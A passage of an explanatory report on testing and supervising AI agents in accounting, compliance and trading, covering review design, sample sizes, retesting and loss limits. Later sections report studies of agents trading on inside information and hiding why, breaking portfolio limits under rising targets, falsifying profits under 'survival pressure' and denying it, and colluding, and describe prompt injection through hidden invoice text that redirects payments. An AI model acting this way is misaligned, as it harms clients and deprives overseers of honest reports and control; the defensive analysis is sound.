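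GPT-4o, the best model on the main test, found 67% of the errors, but only 38% of its flags were correct. Two second-year finance students read 100 of the documents and found between 44% and 61% of the errors, depending on the type. About 84% of their flags were correct. On a separate set of 56 English documents, the newer GPT-5 found 50% of the errors, and 57% of its flags were correct.

The main tests date from May 2025, and current models probably do better. The scoring was also strict, because a model had to name the type of error as well as find the sentence. GPT-4o had an advantage, because the researchers had used it to create the errors. The test leaves out balance sheets and income statements, so it is of little use for judging how well models would check a month-end close. *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models* (2025) did test models on financial statements.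 It found that they could identify planted errors when they had historical data, but had trouble explaining them fully or linking them to accounting standards. Reviewers can use a model's flags to see where to look, but they still have to work out what is wrong.

FinED-Bench also shows that different models can miss the same kinds of error. Six models, including GPT-4o and one from Alibaba's Qwen series, found none of the planted cases of ambiguous wording. GPT-4o found 22% of the calculation errors, and two Qwen models found 13% and 8%. Further training on about 18,000 passages with and without errors raised one Qwen model's overall score, which combines errors found and false alarms, from 43% to 54%.

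Two similar models can miss the same error because they learned from much of the same text by similar methods. If both have learned that analysts add one-off items back to profit, the agent will add the manufacturer's $20m gain and the checker will accept it. They may also share a bad source. If both read the superseded press release, the checker will confirm the agent's outdated figure. If the checker reads the agent's explanation first, it may follow the same reasoning.

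Suppose that 120 of the agent's 200 errors come from misunderstandings that the checker shares. If the checker finds none of those and half of the other 80, it flags 40 real errors, and people catch 24 of them. That leaves 176 errors, the same number as with the random sample.

A checker from another developer may reduce this overlap. Vaccaro and colleagues used a model from a different family to audit the agents that carried out their analysis, but warn that models from different families may still make similar errors. It is also safer to give the checker the original documents without the agent's explanation, have it extract the figure itself, and use ordinary software to compare its figure with the agent's. Before relying on the checker, the firm should test it on errors the agent has made in practice.

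### Designing the review

The reviewer should see each figure beside the passage or table it came from, with the document's date. University of Hamburg's *AI in auditing* describes a tool at a large German audit firm that links passages in a company's management report to the legal disclosure requirements they address. Such links reduce searching, but a better display doesn't guarantee better checking. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), reviewers who saw a detailed list of an agent's steps missed small but important errors. A new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions made reviewers faster and more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate. A firm should judge a new display by the share of errors reviewers catch, because they may like one that doesn't help them catch more.

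For alerts and other judgements, the reviewer can read the evidence and record a provisional decision before seeing the agent's. *Trusting the Tool* reports that deciding first reduces over-reliance on AI. But *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns that such steps take time, can become a formality and may make people stick to a mistaken first view. Dreyfuss and Hoong varied whether specialists saw the application or the AI's signal first and found no systematic effect, although their specialists already relied heavily on their own judgement. The method is probably worth the time for a few hundred serious alerts a month, but not for thousands of address corrections.

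To measure what share of errors reviewers catch, someone outside the review team plants known errors in the queue and keeps a list of them. Software blocks those items from being released. If reviewers find 30 of 50 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 60%, plus or minus about 14 percentage points.

The planted errors have to resemble the agent's real ones. At the catch rates that Beck and colleagues found, reviewers would catch about 57% of a planted set made up half of wrong digits and half of broken rules, but about 41% of the agent's real errors if 80% of those are broken rules. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) notes that planted errors can overstate detection, and that people are known to miss more when what they are looking for is rare. The firm should therefore plant few errors at a time and add up the results over several months.

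Reviewers should also know the agent's actual error rate. *Counting the Bandages* tested reviewers, apparently played by language models, who checked the work of a drafter that was wrong 30% of the time. Reviewers who were told the rate was 3% looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of cases. Those who were told the true rate always looked something up, and no wrong figure reached the client.

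**A daily limit.** If a reviewer can concentrate for six hours a day, they can check 36 items at ten minutes each. Three reviewers can check 2,268 items over 21 working days, enough for the riskiest fifth in the example. Full review would take 14 people. When the queue exceeds the limit, items should wait or go to someone else so that reviewers don't check each one less carefully. Chen and colleagues' results for peak hours suggest that the limit should be hourly as well as daily.

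**Rejecting an item should take no more effort than approving it.** Beck and colleagues required half of their participants to enter the correct value for any figure they marked as wrong, and those people marked fewer figures as wrong. Their overall accuracy didn't fall, because they also rejected fewer correct figures. But a firm that worries mainly about missed errors should let reviewers send an item back with a short reason and have someone else fix it.

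Managers also have to accept the delay that a rejection causes. A reviewer with an approval target has a reason to review less carefully, like the Chinese loan officers who had fallen behind their colleagues. In July 2024, their employer began to include loan quality in its evaluations. After that, personal ties and approval targets did less damage, but fatigue and distrust of the AI did more.

Rewards can also discourage people from looking at the evidence. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, when their bonuses depended on repayment, participants acting as loan officers avoided explanations that could reveal discrimination by the AI. The review screen should therefore show the agent's reasons and sources by default. If reviewers record their own view first, the screen should show them immediately afterwards.

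Juniors should still do some of the work without the agent, such as one valuation a month from the original filings, or every twentieth alert. This takes up some of the time the agent was supposed to save, but it trains the next reviewers. Comparing the juniors' answers with the agent's on the same items can also reveal errors that everyone else has approved.

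## The evidence needed before reducing human review

Reviewing 10,000 items a month at ten minutes each takes 14 people, so a firm with an accurate agent will want to review less of its work. Public benchmark scores can't show whether less review is safe. *Evaluation and Benchmarking Suite for Financial Large Language Models and Agents* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes benchmarking, which ranks models against each other, from evaluation, which determines whether an agent meets a firm's own requirements. The top-ranked agent may fail requirements that a cheaper one meets.

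A hypothetical bank uses an agent to compare ledger entries with bank statements and draft corrections. The agent handles 10,000 items a month, and an accountant approves each one. Before reducing this review, the bank should test the agent on past cases and then on live work alongside staff. It can then gradually withdraw accountants from the review, as long as it can bring them back.

### Defining errors and building a test

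The bank should decide what counts as an error before it sees any results, because afterwards staff will be tempted to excuse mistakes that lower the score. It should also set a separate limit for each level of severity. It might accept minor errors, such as a misleading description, in 3% of items, and moderate ones, such as a cost in the wrong month, in 0.5%. In testing, it might accept no serious errors, such as a false match that hides an unrecorded payment.

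The definition has to cover work the agent fails to finish. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (Ahmadi Achachlouei, 2026) proposes a way to test agents that help banks validate their models. If an agent's output for a test case is missing or invalid, the agent is scored as having missed every fault in that test case. Otherwise, crashing on the hardest cases would improve an agent's score. The method also counts false alarms and unnecessary requests, since an agent could avoid missing anything by escalating everything.

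The test cases should be a random selection of the bank's own recent files, so that they resemble the work to come. The bank can add rare but dangerous cases and score them separately. Each file should contain only what staff knew at the time. If an alert's file includes a later note that the police had called, the agent could get the answer from the note.

As with money-laundering alerts, the original decisions are not a reliable standard for grading the agent. Two experts who had no part in building the agent should judge each case without seeing the original decision, the agent's answer or each other's view, and a third should settle their disagreements. Even well-known benchmarks contain wrong answers. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks, but used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in one of them because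 an earlier study had found errors in the rest. The models' accuracy was significantly higher on those 26 tasks than on the full set.

When errors are rare, experts can agree often without agreeing on which items are wrong. Two experts who each mark 95% of items as correct would agree on 90.5% of them even if they chose at random (0.95² + 0.05²). If they actually agree on 95%, they have reached only about half of the possible agreement beyond chance:

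(95 − 90.5) ÷ (100 − 90.5) = 0.47

Cohen's kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. Ahmadi Achachlouei plans a pilot that would fail if kappa fell below 0.60 for any type of judgement. A low kappa often means that the definition of an error is too vague, and the bank should fix that definition before it concludes that the agent is at fault.

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) recommends dividing the cases into two sets. The firm uses one set to choose the agent's settings and decide which items people will review, then tests those choices on the other set without changing them. The agent passes only if the lower end of the confidence range for its reliability meets the target, so an average above the target is not enough. If the agent fails, the firm can change the settings but needs new cases for the next test.

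### Comparing the agent with people and ordinary software

The bank also has to know how often its own accountants are wrong. It can have some of them do the test cases without the agent, under normal time pressure, and have the experts score their answers mixed in with the agent's. If the accountants get 1.5% of items wrong and the agent gets 0.8% wrong, requiring the agent to reach 0.1% before reducing review might keep the worse process in place. But the bank should also compare how serious the errors are, since the agent's may include false matches that no accountant would make.

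Comparing the agent only with manual work can overstate its benefit. When a bank introduces an agent, it often also organizes its records and adds automatic checks, which may account for much of the improvement. Ahmadi Achachlouei therefore compares the agent with a process that has the same organized records and automatic checks but no language model, and credits the agent with detecting a fault only if the checks missed it.

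To test this scoring method, Ahmadi Achachlouei wrote five simple programs that imitate good and bad agents. One bad program only repeated the automatic checks' findings. Another also asked for more evidence in every case, a third reported harmless differences as defects, and a fourth accepted every claim the model's developer made. All four got four of six cases right and found three of the five planted faults, the same three the automatic checks had already found. Only the good program found the other two. The results show how scores can mislead, but not how often real agents behave this way, because no real agent has taken the test yet.

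### How many cases are enough

Suppose the agent makes no errors in n independent test cases. If its true error rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If an agent completes n independent cases without an error, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/n, where 3 approximates the natural logarithm of 20. It would therefore take 300 cases without an error to support a claim that the rate is below 1%, and 3,000 to support a claim that it is below 0.1%. A pilot of 12 cases without an error is still consistent with an error rate of about 22%, using the exact formula because 3/n is less accurate for small samples.

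A test that allows no errors also rejects many good agents. The bank can reduce this problem with a larger test that allows one or two. Each of the following tests supports "below 1%" equally well:

| Test | Chance of passing if the true error rate is 0.1% | Chance of passing if it is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 299 cases, no errors | 74% | 22% |
| 473 cases, at most one error | 92% | 32% |
| 628 cases, at most two errors | 97% | 39% |

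The bank has to choose the test in advance, because if it keeps adding cases until the result looks good, a bad agent gets several chances to pass. Ahmadi Achachlouei would allow one planned extension, but with a stricter standard both before and after it. Testing many agents causes a similar problem. If a bank tests twenty agents whose true error rate is 1%, each has about a 5% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

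The calculation also assumes that the people checking the test find every error. If they find only 60%, as in the earlier example of 10,000 reviewed items, 300 apparently clean cases support only the claim that the error rate is below 1.7%. The bank would need about 500 such cases to support a claim of below 1%. This is another reason to have two experts judge each case.

Detecting rare errors requires much larger samples. In the earlier example of 10,000 money-laundering alerts, the agent was wrong in 0.26% of the alerts it closed. A random sample of 300 closed alerts has about a 45% chance of containing no wrong closures. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the bank would have to recheck about 1,140 closed alerts.

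For alerts, it is more efficient to test the agent on past cases the bank knows were suspicious. If the agent escalates all of 59 such cases, the result supports a miss rate below 5%. But somebody caught these cases, so they may be easier to detect than the ones everybody missed.

### Repeated runs and long tasks

An agent can give different answers to the same question, which a single run doesn't reveal. An agent with a 90% chance of getting a task right on each run has only a 43% chance of getting it right eight times in a row (0.9⁸). Published scores too often come from a single run, according to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which ran 500 tasks ten times each.

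Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, ran agents repeatedly on 50 synthetic compliance alerts. Claude Sonnet 4 made the same decision in all three runs on 82% of the alerts, and Claude Opus 4 on 72%. Newer models may not be much more consistent than these 2025 models. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times on models released up to mid-2026 and found that consistency had improved far less than accuracy. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

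Small models also did well in an earlier test of financial tasks in *LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025). Two small models gave identical output every time, while a much larger one did so only 12.5% of the time. But a consistent agent can still be wrong. *DFAH-Bench* (2026) notes that an agent may repeat a decision because it overlooks the same fact each time. In Khatchadourian's test, one small model made the same decision in all eight runs on every alert. The software recorded "investigate" whenever it couldn't read the model's decision, which may explain some of that agreement.

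Two agents can both be right 90% of the time but fail differently. One might have a 90% chance of getting any task right, while the other always gets nine tasks right and always fails the tenth. Running each task three times and comparing the answers would expose many of the first agent's errors but none of the second's. The second agent is easier to manage, though, if the bank can recognise the tasks it fails, because the bank can send all of those to people. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) found persistent failures of this kind. On one class of analytical tasks, 11 of 13 agents did not get a single task right in all three attempts.

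An agent may also reach the same decision by different steps. In one of Khatchadourian's cases, a trade record contained a negative price. The agent quarantined the record in all three runs, but called the tool for referring problems to a person in only one of them. A test that compared only the decisions would have missed this difference. The bank should therefore compare the audit logs as well, and investigate when an important step appears in some runs but not others.

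Errors also compound over long tasks, as in the earlier valuation with 30 steps. An agent that is 99% accurate at each step will complete a task of 20 independent steps without error 82% of the time. To complete 99% of such tasks correctly, it would need about 99.95% accuracy at each step. Checks between steps can raise the share of tasks completed correctly by catching an error before the next step uses it. The bank should score finished items with those checks in place, because a high score per step is a poor guide to the accuracy of the result.

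### Running the agent alongside staff

Unlike past cases, a parallel run can show how an agent handles this month's data, late documents and system failures. The agent works on live items while staff do the same items without seeing its output, and the bank uses only the staff's work. The experts then judge every item on which the two disagree, without knowing which answer came from the agent. They also judge a random sample of the items on which they agree, because the agent and staff may have made the same mistake.

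A parallel run is expensive because the bank pays for the old process, the new one and the experts. But it may be the bank's last chance to get answers on live work from accountants who haven't seen the agent's draft. Once accountants start from that draft, automation bias can affect their decisions, and a high approval rate no longer shows that the agent was right. The run should include at least one quarter-end, when unusual entries are most common.

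### When review costs more than it saves

The bank also has to decide how accurate the agent must be before it reduces review. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that review costs $15 an item and catches 60% of errors, and that an uncaught error costs $5,000. If the agent's error rate is p, reviewing an item saves p × 60% × $5,000, or $3,000p, on average. Review breaks even at an error rate of 0.5%, where $3,000p equals $15, and saves more than it costs above that rate.

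The break-even rate depends heavily on the cost of an error, and so does the evidence the bank needs:

| Cost of an error | Break-even error rate | Clean cases needed to show a lower rate |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 5% | 60 |
| $5,000 | 0.5% | 600 |
| $50,000 | 0.05% | 6,000 |
| $500,000 | 0.005% | 60,000 |

After a few days of testing, the bank could justify ending human review where errors cost little. Where an error would cost $500,000, it would need six months of error-free work at 10,000 items a month, with experts checking every item.

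If reviewers catch only 30% of errors, the break-even rate doubles to 1%. A bank with careless reviewers would usually do better to improve its review than to reduce it, although the higher break-even rate, taken alone, favors reducing it.

An average error rate can hide a group of items that still needs review. Suppose the agent's overall error rate is 0.4%, just below the break-even rate for review, and the riskiest fifth of items contains 70% of the errors. The error rate is then 1.4% in that fifth and 0.15% in the rest. The bank should keep reviewing the riskiest fifth and could stop reviewing the rest.

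The average cost of an error can mislead in a similar way. Suppose nine errors cost $200 each and a tenth costs $48,200, so the average is $5,000. If reviewers catch only the nine small errors, they catch 90% of the errors but prevent just $1,800 of the $50,000 in losses. The bank should therefore measure how much of the loss reviewers prevent. It should also count losses to other people, because a missed money-laundering case may cost the bank nothing but hurt the victims of the original crime.

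The bank also has to recover what it spent on testing and running the agent. Ahmadi Achachlouei gives a formula for the hours of staff time an agent must save on each job:

(fixed cost ÷ number of jobs + running cost per job) ÷ cost of a staff hour

If an agent has a fixed cost of $100,000 and running costs of $100 a job, and staff cost $150 an hour, the agent has to save about 67 hours a job to break even over ten jobs, or 14 hours a job over fifty. These savings are net of the time people spend checking and correcting the agent's work. The lower end of the confidence range for hours saved has to exceed the break-even threshold, so a few weeks of good results are not enough.

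### From full review to sampling

The invented bank could set out the stages in advance like this:

| Stage | What people do | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Past cases | All the live work | At most two moderate errors in 1,260 unseen cases, and no serious ones |
| Parallel run | All the live work, without seeing the agent's | Three months with fewer errors than staff at each level of severity |
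| Full review | Approve every item | Reviewers find at least 60% of planted errors, and the agent's error rate has not risen |
| Partial review | Approve the riskiest fifth and 600 random items from the rest | The error rate in the rest is below 0.5%, including the upper limit |
| Sampling | Check 600 random items a month after posting | None; this is the last stage |

The test on past cases supports an error rate below 0.5%, the break-even point. During partial review, the random items provide evidence about work that people would otherwise not see. Even in the last stage, the bank might still require prior approval for the largest corrections.

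Under partial review, the bank's results depend on both the agent and the reviewers. Suppose the agent completes 80% of the items without review and gets 99.5% of them right, while 95% of the reviewed items end up right:

(80% × 99.5%) + (20% × 95%) = 98.6%

Wrong items that were reviewed make up 1% of all items, and wrong items that were not reviewed make up only 0.4%, because the bank sends the hard cases to people. Chatrath and colleagues use a formula like this to find the weakest human review that still lets the whole process meet its target. If the bank's target is for 98.5% of all items to be right, at least 94.5% of reviewed items have to end up right.

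The agent's own confidence may be a poor guide to which items need review. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models had become better at estimating their overall accuracy, but not consistently better at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones. In the test mentioned earlier, Chatrath and colleagues used stated confidence to select medical-record audits for review, and two almost equally accurate agents needed very different amounts of review to reach a reliability target of 76%. A bank would need a much higher target, but it should still compare how much review each agent needs to reach it. The bank can also select items by plain facts, such as a large amount or an unfamiliar statement format.

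A drop in human interventions can look like a gain in efficiency even when results get worse. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) simulated an agent on records of a business process and gradually let it do more without help. Human interventions fell from an average of 3.02 to 1.90 per case, but the share of cases completed safely also fell, from 55.6% to 45.2%.

The bank also has to decide in advance which results will restore full review. If the agent's usual error rate is 0.2%, a monthly sample of 600 will contain 1.2 errors on average. Suppose the bank restores full review when a sample contains four or more errors. If the error rate stayed the same, this would still happen by chance in about 3% of months. The rule would detect a rise to 1% within a month 85% of the time, but a rise to 0.5% only 35% of the time. The bank could add up results over several months to catch smaller changes.

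The bank should also restore full review after one serious error, however good the average, or after a change it has not tested. Like the triggers for suspension, these rules should take effect without a meeting.

If the bank has kept only three of its 14 reviewers, they can check 2,268 items a month. The agent should handle no more than that until the bank has found the cause. The remaining items will have to wait or go to staff who still know how to do the work by hand.

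### When clean results mislead

The 3/n rule assumes that cases are independent, which is often false. Suppose the bank's 300 clean cases come from 12 statement formats, with 25 cases each. If the agent reads either every statement in a format correctly or none of them, the bank has tested only 12 independent cases. The upper limit on the error rate is then about 22% of formats rather than 1% of items. Chatrath and colleagues warn that cases from the same customer or account also need to count as a group, and that running one case many times does not create new cases. The bank should test as many formats as it can and, when it finds an error, search for every other item affected by the same cause.

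Clean results are also weak evidence of how the agent will handle work that didn't exist during the test. If the bank starts accepting instant payments in July, its spring test cases won't include any. It should review every instant payment until it has a large enough sample of them. For existing products, testing the newest cases separately can give some warning, since a lower score on them suggests that the work is changing.

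Customers may change their behavior in response to the agent. If fraudsters learn that nobody reviews corrections under $500, they will keep their thefts below $500, and the agent's record on last year's small items will no longer be relevant. The bank should keep its rules for selecting items secret and include small items in the random sample. It can also have staff test the agent with new frauds they invent, although staff may not anticipate what real criminals will do.

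The agent's training data may have included the test questions. If the test asks for a figure from a well-known company's 2023 annual report, the model might have memorized the number without being able to extract one from a new report. Testing on the bank's private files avoids most of this problem, provided the supplier isn't allowed to train on them. The bank can also change the names and amounts in the test documents and check whether the agent's answers change to match.

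A test can also give away its answers through hints in its files. Ahmadi Achachlouei added reworded hints to the test files, such as a mention of a "superseded parameter table", and all of them got past 64 automatic checks. Someone who did not write the test should therefore read the files for clues.

### Retesting after a change

Evidence about one version of an agent does not automatically apply to the next. IBM Promontory's *Beyond the Black Box* recommends contract terms that cover suppliers' updates, compatibility tests and monitoring afterwards. If the supplier lets customers stay on a fixed version, the bank can test the new one before switching. The bank should start testing early, because suppliers eventually withdraw old versions.

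Changing an agent's instructions can affect its results as much as changing the model. Rabanser and colleagues found that many models handled tool failures well but gave different results when someone reworded the task without changing its meaning. *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (2025) lists prompt design among the things validators should examine. The bank should therefore retest the agent after a change to its instructions, tools or data sources, even if the supplier has changed nothing.

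It is hard to tell from overall scores whether a change made the agent worse. In *LLM regression testing*, Arnob (2026) ran the same model ten times on the same 150 maths problems without changing anything. The scores ranged from 81.3% to 86.0%, and 22% of the pairs of runs differed by at least three percentage points. A bank that retested its agent once and saw a three-point fall could easily reverse a harmless update.

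A paired test is more informative because it compares the two versions case by case. Suppose the bank runs both on 300 old cases and they differ on 14, with the old version right on 12 of these and the new one right on two. If the versions were equally good, a split this uneven would happen about 1.3% of the time, so the new version is probably worse. In Arnob's experiment, a paired test correctly found no change between runs.

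If the bank runs each case several times, it can also compare the number of successes per case, as *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) does. This would show whether, for example, the agent now gets a case right only once in three attempts when it used to get it right every time. The bank should also read the cases where the agent's results got worse, because they may share a cause that it can fix.

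Old cases show whether the new version has lost an ability, but they become less useful as people adjust the agent to pass them. The bank should therefore also test it on new cases from its monthly random sample. After a major update, the new version should go back to full review until it has its own clean record. For a small change to the instructions, a paired test and a month of extra sampling may be enough. Morrison Foerster note that the OCC's framework allows this kind of judgement, since the scope and frequency of validation may depend on how fast a system changes and whether a supplier updates it continuously.

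### Rare disasters

The strongest reason to distrust sampling is that it can easily miss rare disasters. If one item in 100,000 led to a loss of $10m, the invented bank would suffer such a loss about once every ten months, but a test of 3,000 cases would have a 97% chance of containing none. To show that the rate was below one in 100,000, the bank would need about 300,000 cases without such a loss, which would take 30 months with experts checking every item.

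Even a more elaborate statistic depends mostly on assumptions if the sample used to estimate it contains no disasters. Chatrath and colleagues, for example, let a firm set a limit on the probability of a severe event, or on the average loss in the worst cases. Setting either limit makes the firm specify what it wants to avoid, but the firm still has to estimate the probability or loss from a sample.

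Limiting the possible loss is better because safety then doesn't depend on estimating the agent's error rate. Rabanser and colleagues treat severe failures as a separate constraint because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% can have an excellent average. In the invented bank, the ledger software could reject any correction above $20,000 and stop the agent once its corrections for the day reached $100,000. Without the daily limit, many small mistakes could add up to a large loss.

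Such limits work only when software can measure the harm before it happens. They don't help with a missed sanctions match or a wrong capital ratio, where one small entry can have serious consequences. For that work, the bank should keep requiring human approval before the agent acts, even after thousands of clean cases. It should also have an independent check, such as a second calculation from the original records, because a reviewer who catches 60% of errors still misses the other 40%.

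## Payments, trading and lending without prior approval

A cap on an agent's ledger corrections limits the damage from unreviewed mistakes. Caps matter even more when an agent pays suppliers, trades shares or grants loans without prior approval, because its mistakes take effect at once and are often hard to undo.

An agent can also repeat a mistake faster than people can react. Suppose an agent misreads a new invoice format and pays each invoice twice. If it processes 40 invoices a minute and a supervisor takes 15 minutes to notice the problem and stop it, it will have paid 600 invoices twice.

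Some errors take longer to notice than others. A wrong payment usually shows up when someone reconciles the account the next day. A wrong trade may be visible immediately, but the firm can only sell the shares at whatever price others will pay. A bad loan can look fine for months, until the borrower misses a payment.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Such losses could grow quickly with ordinary software, long before AI agents existed. On 1 August 2012, the software that Knight Capital, an American broker, used to send orders to the market malfunctioned, and the firm eventually lost more than $460m. According to the SEC (2013), the US securities regulator, Knight had left an unused function in this software and broken it in 2005 by moving a section of code. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code incorrectly, and some customer orders then triggered the broken function. That function could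 not detect when an order was complete, so it kept sending more orders.

In the first 45 minutes of trading, the software sent more than 4 million orders, about 1,500 a second, while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight traded 397 million shares and acquired several billion dollars' worth of positions it didn't want. Averaged over the 45 minutes, the loss was about $10m a minute.

Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight had sent a group of staff 97 emails that identified an error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

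The US market access rule of 2010 already required brokers to guard against such failures. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* explains that a broker's controls must address erroneous orders, duplicate orders, and orders that exceed preset limits on total credit and capital. The rule applies to the broker whatever produces the order, including an AI agent.

Knight had some financial limits, but they could not block orders that took the whole firm over its capital threshold. It also had no control that compared the orders leaving the software with the orders coming in. A control that allowed 100 outgoing orders for each customer order would have stopped the software after at most 21,200 orders, about half a percent of the number it sent. If the loss had shrunk in proportion, it would have been about $2.4m.

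Knight's software followed its code, and better testing could have exposed the fault. An agent is harder to test because it can take a harmful step that no programmer wrote.

### Breaking a rule to reach a target

An agent given a target may break a rule because that is the easiest way to reach the target. In a 2023 experiment by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, GPT-4 illegally used inside information to trade shares for a simulated firm, then hid the real reason for the trades from its manager.

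Newer models still break rules under pressure. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) tested eight of them, including GPT-5.4, on 828 cases in which an agent makes an economic decision, such as placing a trade or setting a wage. The models broke a rule in 8.5% to 40.6% of their actions. The study did not test the strongest models of late 2026, so the rates may not apply to them.

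In some cases a user openly asked the agent to break a rule, while in others the agent had only a target to meet. One rule limited how much of a portfolio the agent could put into a single asset. All eight models refused when a user asked them to exceed this limit, but two of them exceeded it more than 90% of the time when they had only a target for returns. A bank that tests an agent only by asking it to break rules could therefore wrongly conclude that the agent is safe.

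Ling and colleagues also ran the agents for 30 rounds with a memory of earlier rounds, raising the target for returns every ten rounds. In the first ten rounds, every model kept to the limit. In the next ten, when no permitted trade could reach the target, the models broke the limit in 87.5% of their actions on average. No model broke the limit in a comparison group whose target stayed the same.

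GPT-5.4 broke a rule in 0.3% of its actions when each portfolio decision was a separate test, but in every action once the target had risen. Violations rose this abruptly in seven of the eight models, so a bank that waits for a gradual rise would notice too late. An ordinary annual target can become impossible to meet when markets fall. A bank should therefore test its agent with targets the agent can't meet, give it a way to report the problem, and retest it whenever the target rises.

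Ordinary software can enforce a position limit by rejecting any order that would exceed it. False reports are harder to block. In *Survive at All Costs*, a March 2026 paper, four models each acted as a company's financial manager under what the researchers call "survival pressure". All four correctly reported the profits of the first two years, but each sometimes reported a false profit in the three loss-making years that followed. When the researchers confronted the models with evidence, three of the four denied having changed the data.

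An agent's own account of its work is poor evidence. The tools it uses should write the audit log, and the agent should have no permission to edit it. Ordinary software can then compare the agent's report with the log.

In *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*, Galletti (2026) warns that even unexpected steps that break no rule can create weaknesses that are hard to spot and that compound as the agent keeps working in a bank's systems. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use.

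### Instructions hidden in documents

A language model receives both its instructions and the documents it reads as text, so it can mistake a sentence in a document for an instruction. Attackers can exploit this by planting instructions where the agent will read them, a method called prompt injection.

A criminal could send an invoice with white text on a white background, claiming that the supplier has changed banks and giving a new account number. A clerk would not see this text, but an agent that extracts the text from the file would read it and might pay the new account. Attackers can hide similar text in emails, web pages or the reference field of a payment.

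Ling and colleagues tested a related weakness. In about a third of their cases, the user's request was legitimate, but someone else, such as a client or counterparty, pressed the agent to break a rule. The models did so in 7.8% to 48.1% of their actions. These results show that an agent may act on the wishes of people it isn't working for, but they don't measure how often hidden text would succeed, because the pressure was open.

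A bank can screen documents for suspicious text, but an attacker can keep sending new versions. If a filter stops 99% of malicious documents and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 versions gets through is 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). It is safer to assume that some hidden instructions will reach the agent and to limit what it can do after reading them.

The best protection is to give each agent the least access it needs. An agent that reads invoices does not need to be able to change a supplier's bank details. The payment system can take the account number from the approved-supplier file, and a person can confirm any change by calling the supplier at a phone number already in the file.

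The bank can also separate reading from paying. One agent reads the invoice and fills in a form that accepts only an invoice number, a date and an amount. The software that makes the payment receives the form but not the invoice. A hidden instruction in the invoice can't pass through a field that accepts only numbers, but it might still cause the first agent to enter $9,000 instead of $4,000. Comparing the amount with the original order would catch that error.

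### When many agents act alike

Some failures involve many agents at once. Suppose ten funds each use an agent that has a 1% chance of wrongly selling a particular company's shares on a given day. If the agents' errors are independent, all ten will almost never make this mistake on the same day. But if they all use the same model, they could all misread the same announcement, and the chance that all ten wrongly sell could be as high as 1%. Their combined sales would push the price down, which might lead other funds to sell too.

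Some evidence suggests that models favour the same investments. Institutional Investor cites research from the National Bureau of Economic Research in which leading language models put an average of 41% of their portfolios into semiconductor stocks and favoured companies with nearly ten times the news coverage of the average public company.

Traders herd when they ignore their private information and copy other traders. In a Federal Reserve study, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated classic herding experiments with language models in place of people. They found that the models relied mainly on their own information and herded less than people, which could mean fewer price bubbles.

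*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes results for AI models in an experiment first run on finance professionals. The models followed their private information 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for people. Information cascades, in which traders follow the crowd and their trades stop revealing what they know, appeared in 0–9% of the models' decisions and about 20% of the people's.

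However, Hansen and Lee could make the models herd by telling them to maximise profit, which is what a firm would normally want from a trading agent. Herding can be rational. Suppose each trader's information is right 70% of the time, and two traders have bought based on theirs. A third has information that favours selling. This cancels out one of the two purchases, leaving a 70% chance that the share is worth buying. If the price hasn't risen yet, the third trader should buy as well. But a fourth trader learns nothing new from that purchase, and if the first two were wrong, the traders after them repeat the mistake.

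In the experiments, each trader also had separate information, while real agents often read the same filings and news, so ten agents could make the same trade without copying anyone. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* adds that nobody has tested whether agents rely more on the crowd when markets are under stress. It also argues that using different models won't prevent herding if the agents still react to each other.

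Studies of simulated markets are less encouraging. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found that AI traders in a simulated market showed many of the biases of human investors, though changing their instructions could reduce these biases. *Machine Spirits* (2026) found that models trying to maximise earnings may make prices more volatile, and that it is hard to predict whether a bubble will form. Hansen and Lee's result is good evidence that language models don't blindly copy a crowd, but it only weakly supports the idea that they will make markets calmer.

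**Learned collusion.** Trading programs can also learn to avoid competing with each other. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2023), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated traders that use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to prefer actions that earned more. A trader with private information has a reason to trade cautiously, because a large order moves the price and reveals the information. If several such traders all hold back, each can earn more than under competition, while prices reflect less of what they know. The simulated traders earned these higher profits without any agreement, communication or intent.

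Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that there can be no collusion without an agreement. The distinction matters legally, but other traders lose the benefits of competition either way. A better reason for caution is that Dou and colleagues did not test language models. An agent whose model stays fixed doesn't learn from its profits in the same way, although one that keeps a memory of past trades might. A single firm would struggle to detect such collusion because the evidence is spread across several firms' trades, which exchanges and regulators can compare.

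Agents inside one firm might also copy bad behavior from each other. For example, one agent might add a false balancing entry to make its accounts agree, and others that read its work might start doing the same. The firm would then have to stop the first agent, remove its entries from any shared records, and check every agent that had read them. Giving agents separate memories would make this easier, since fewer of them would see the bad example.

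### Matching limits to failures

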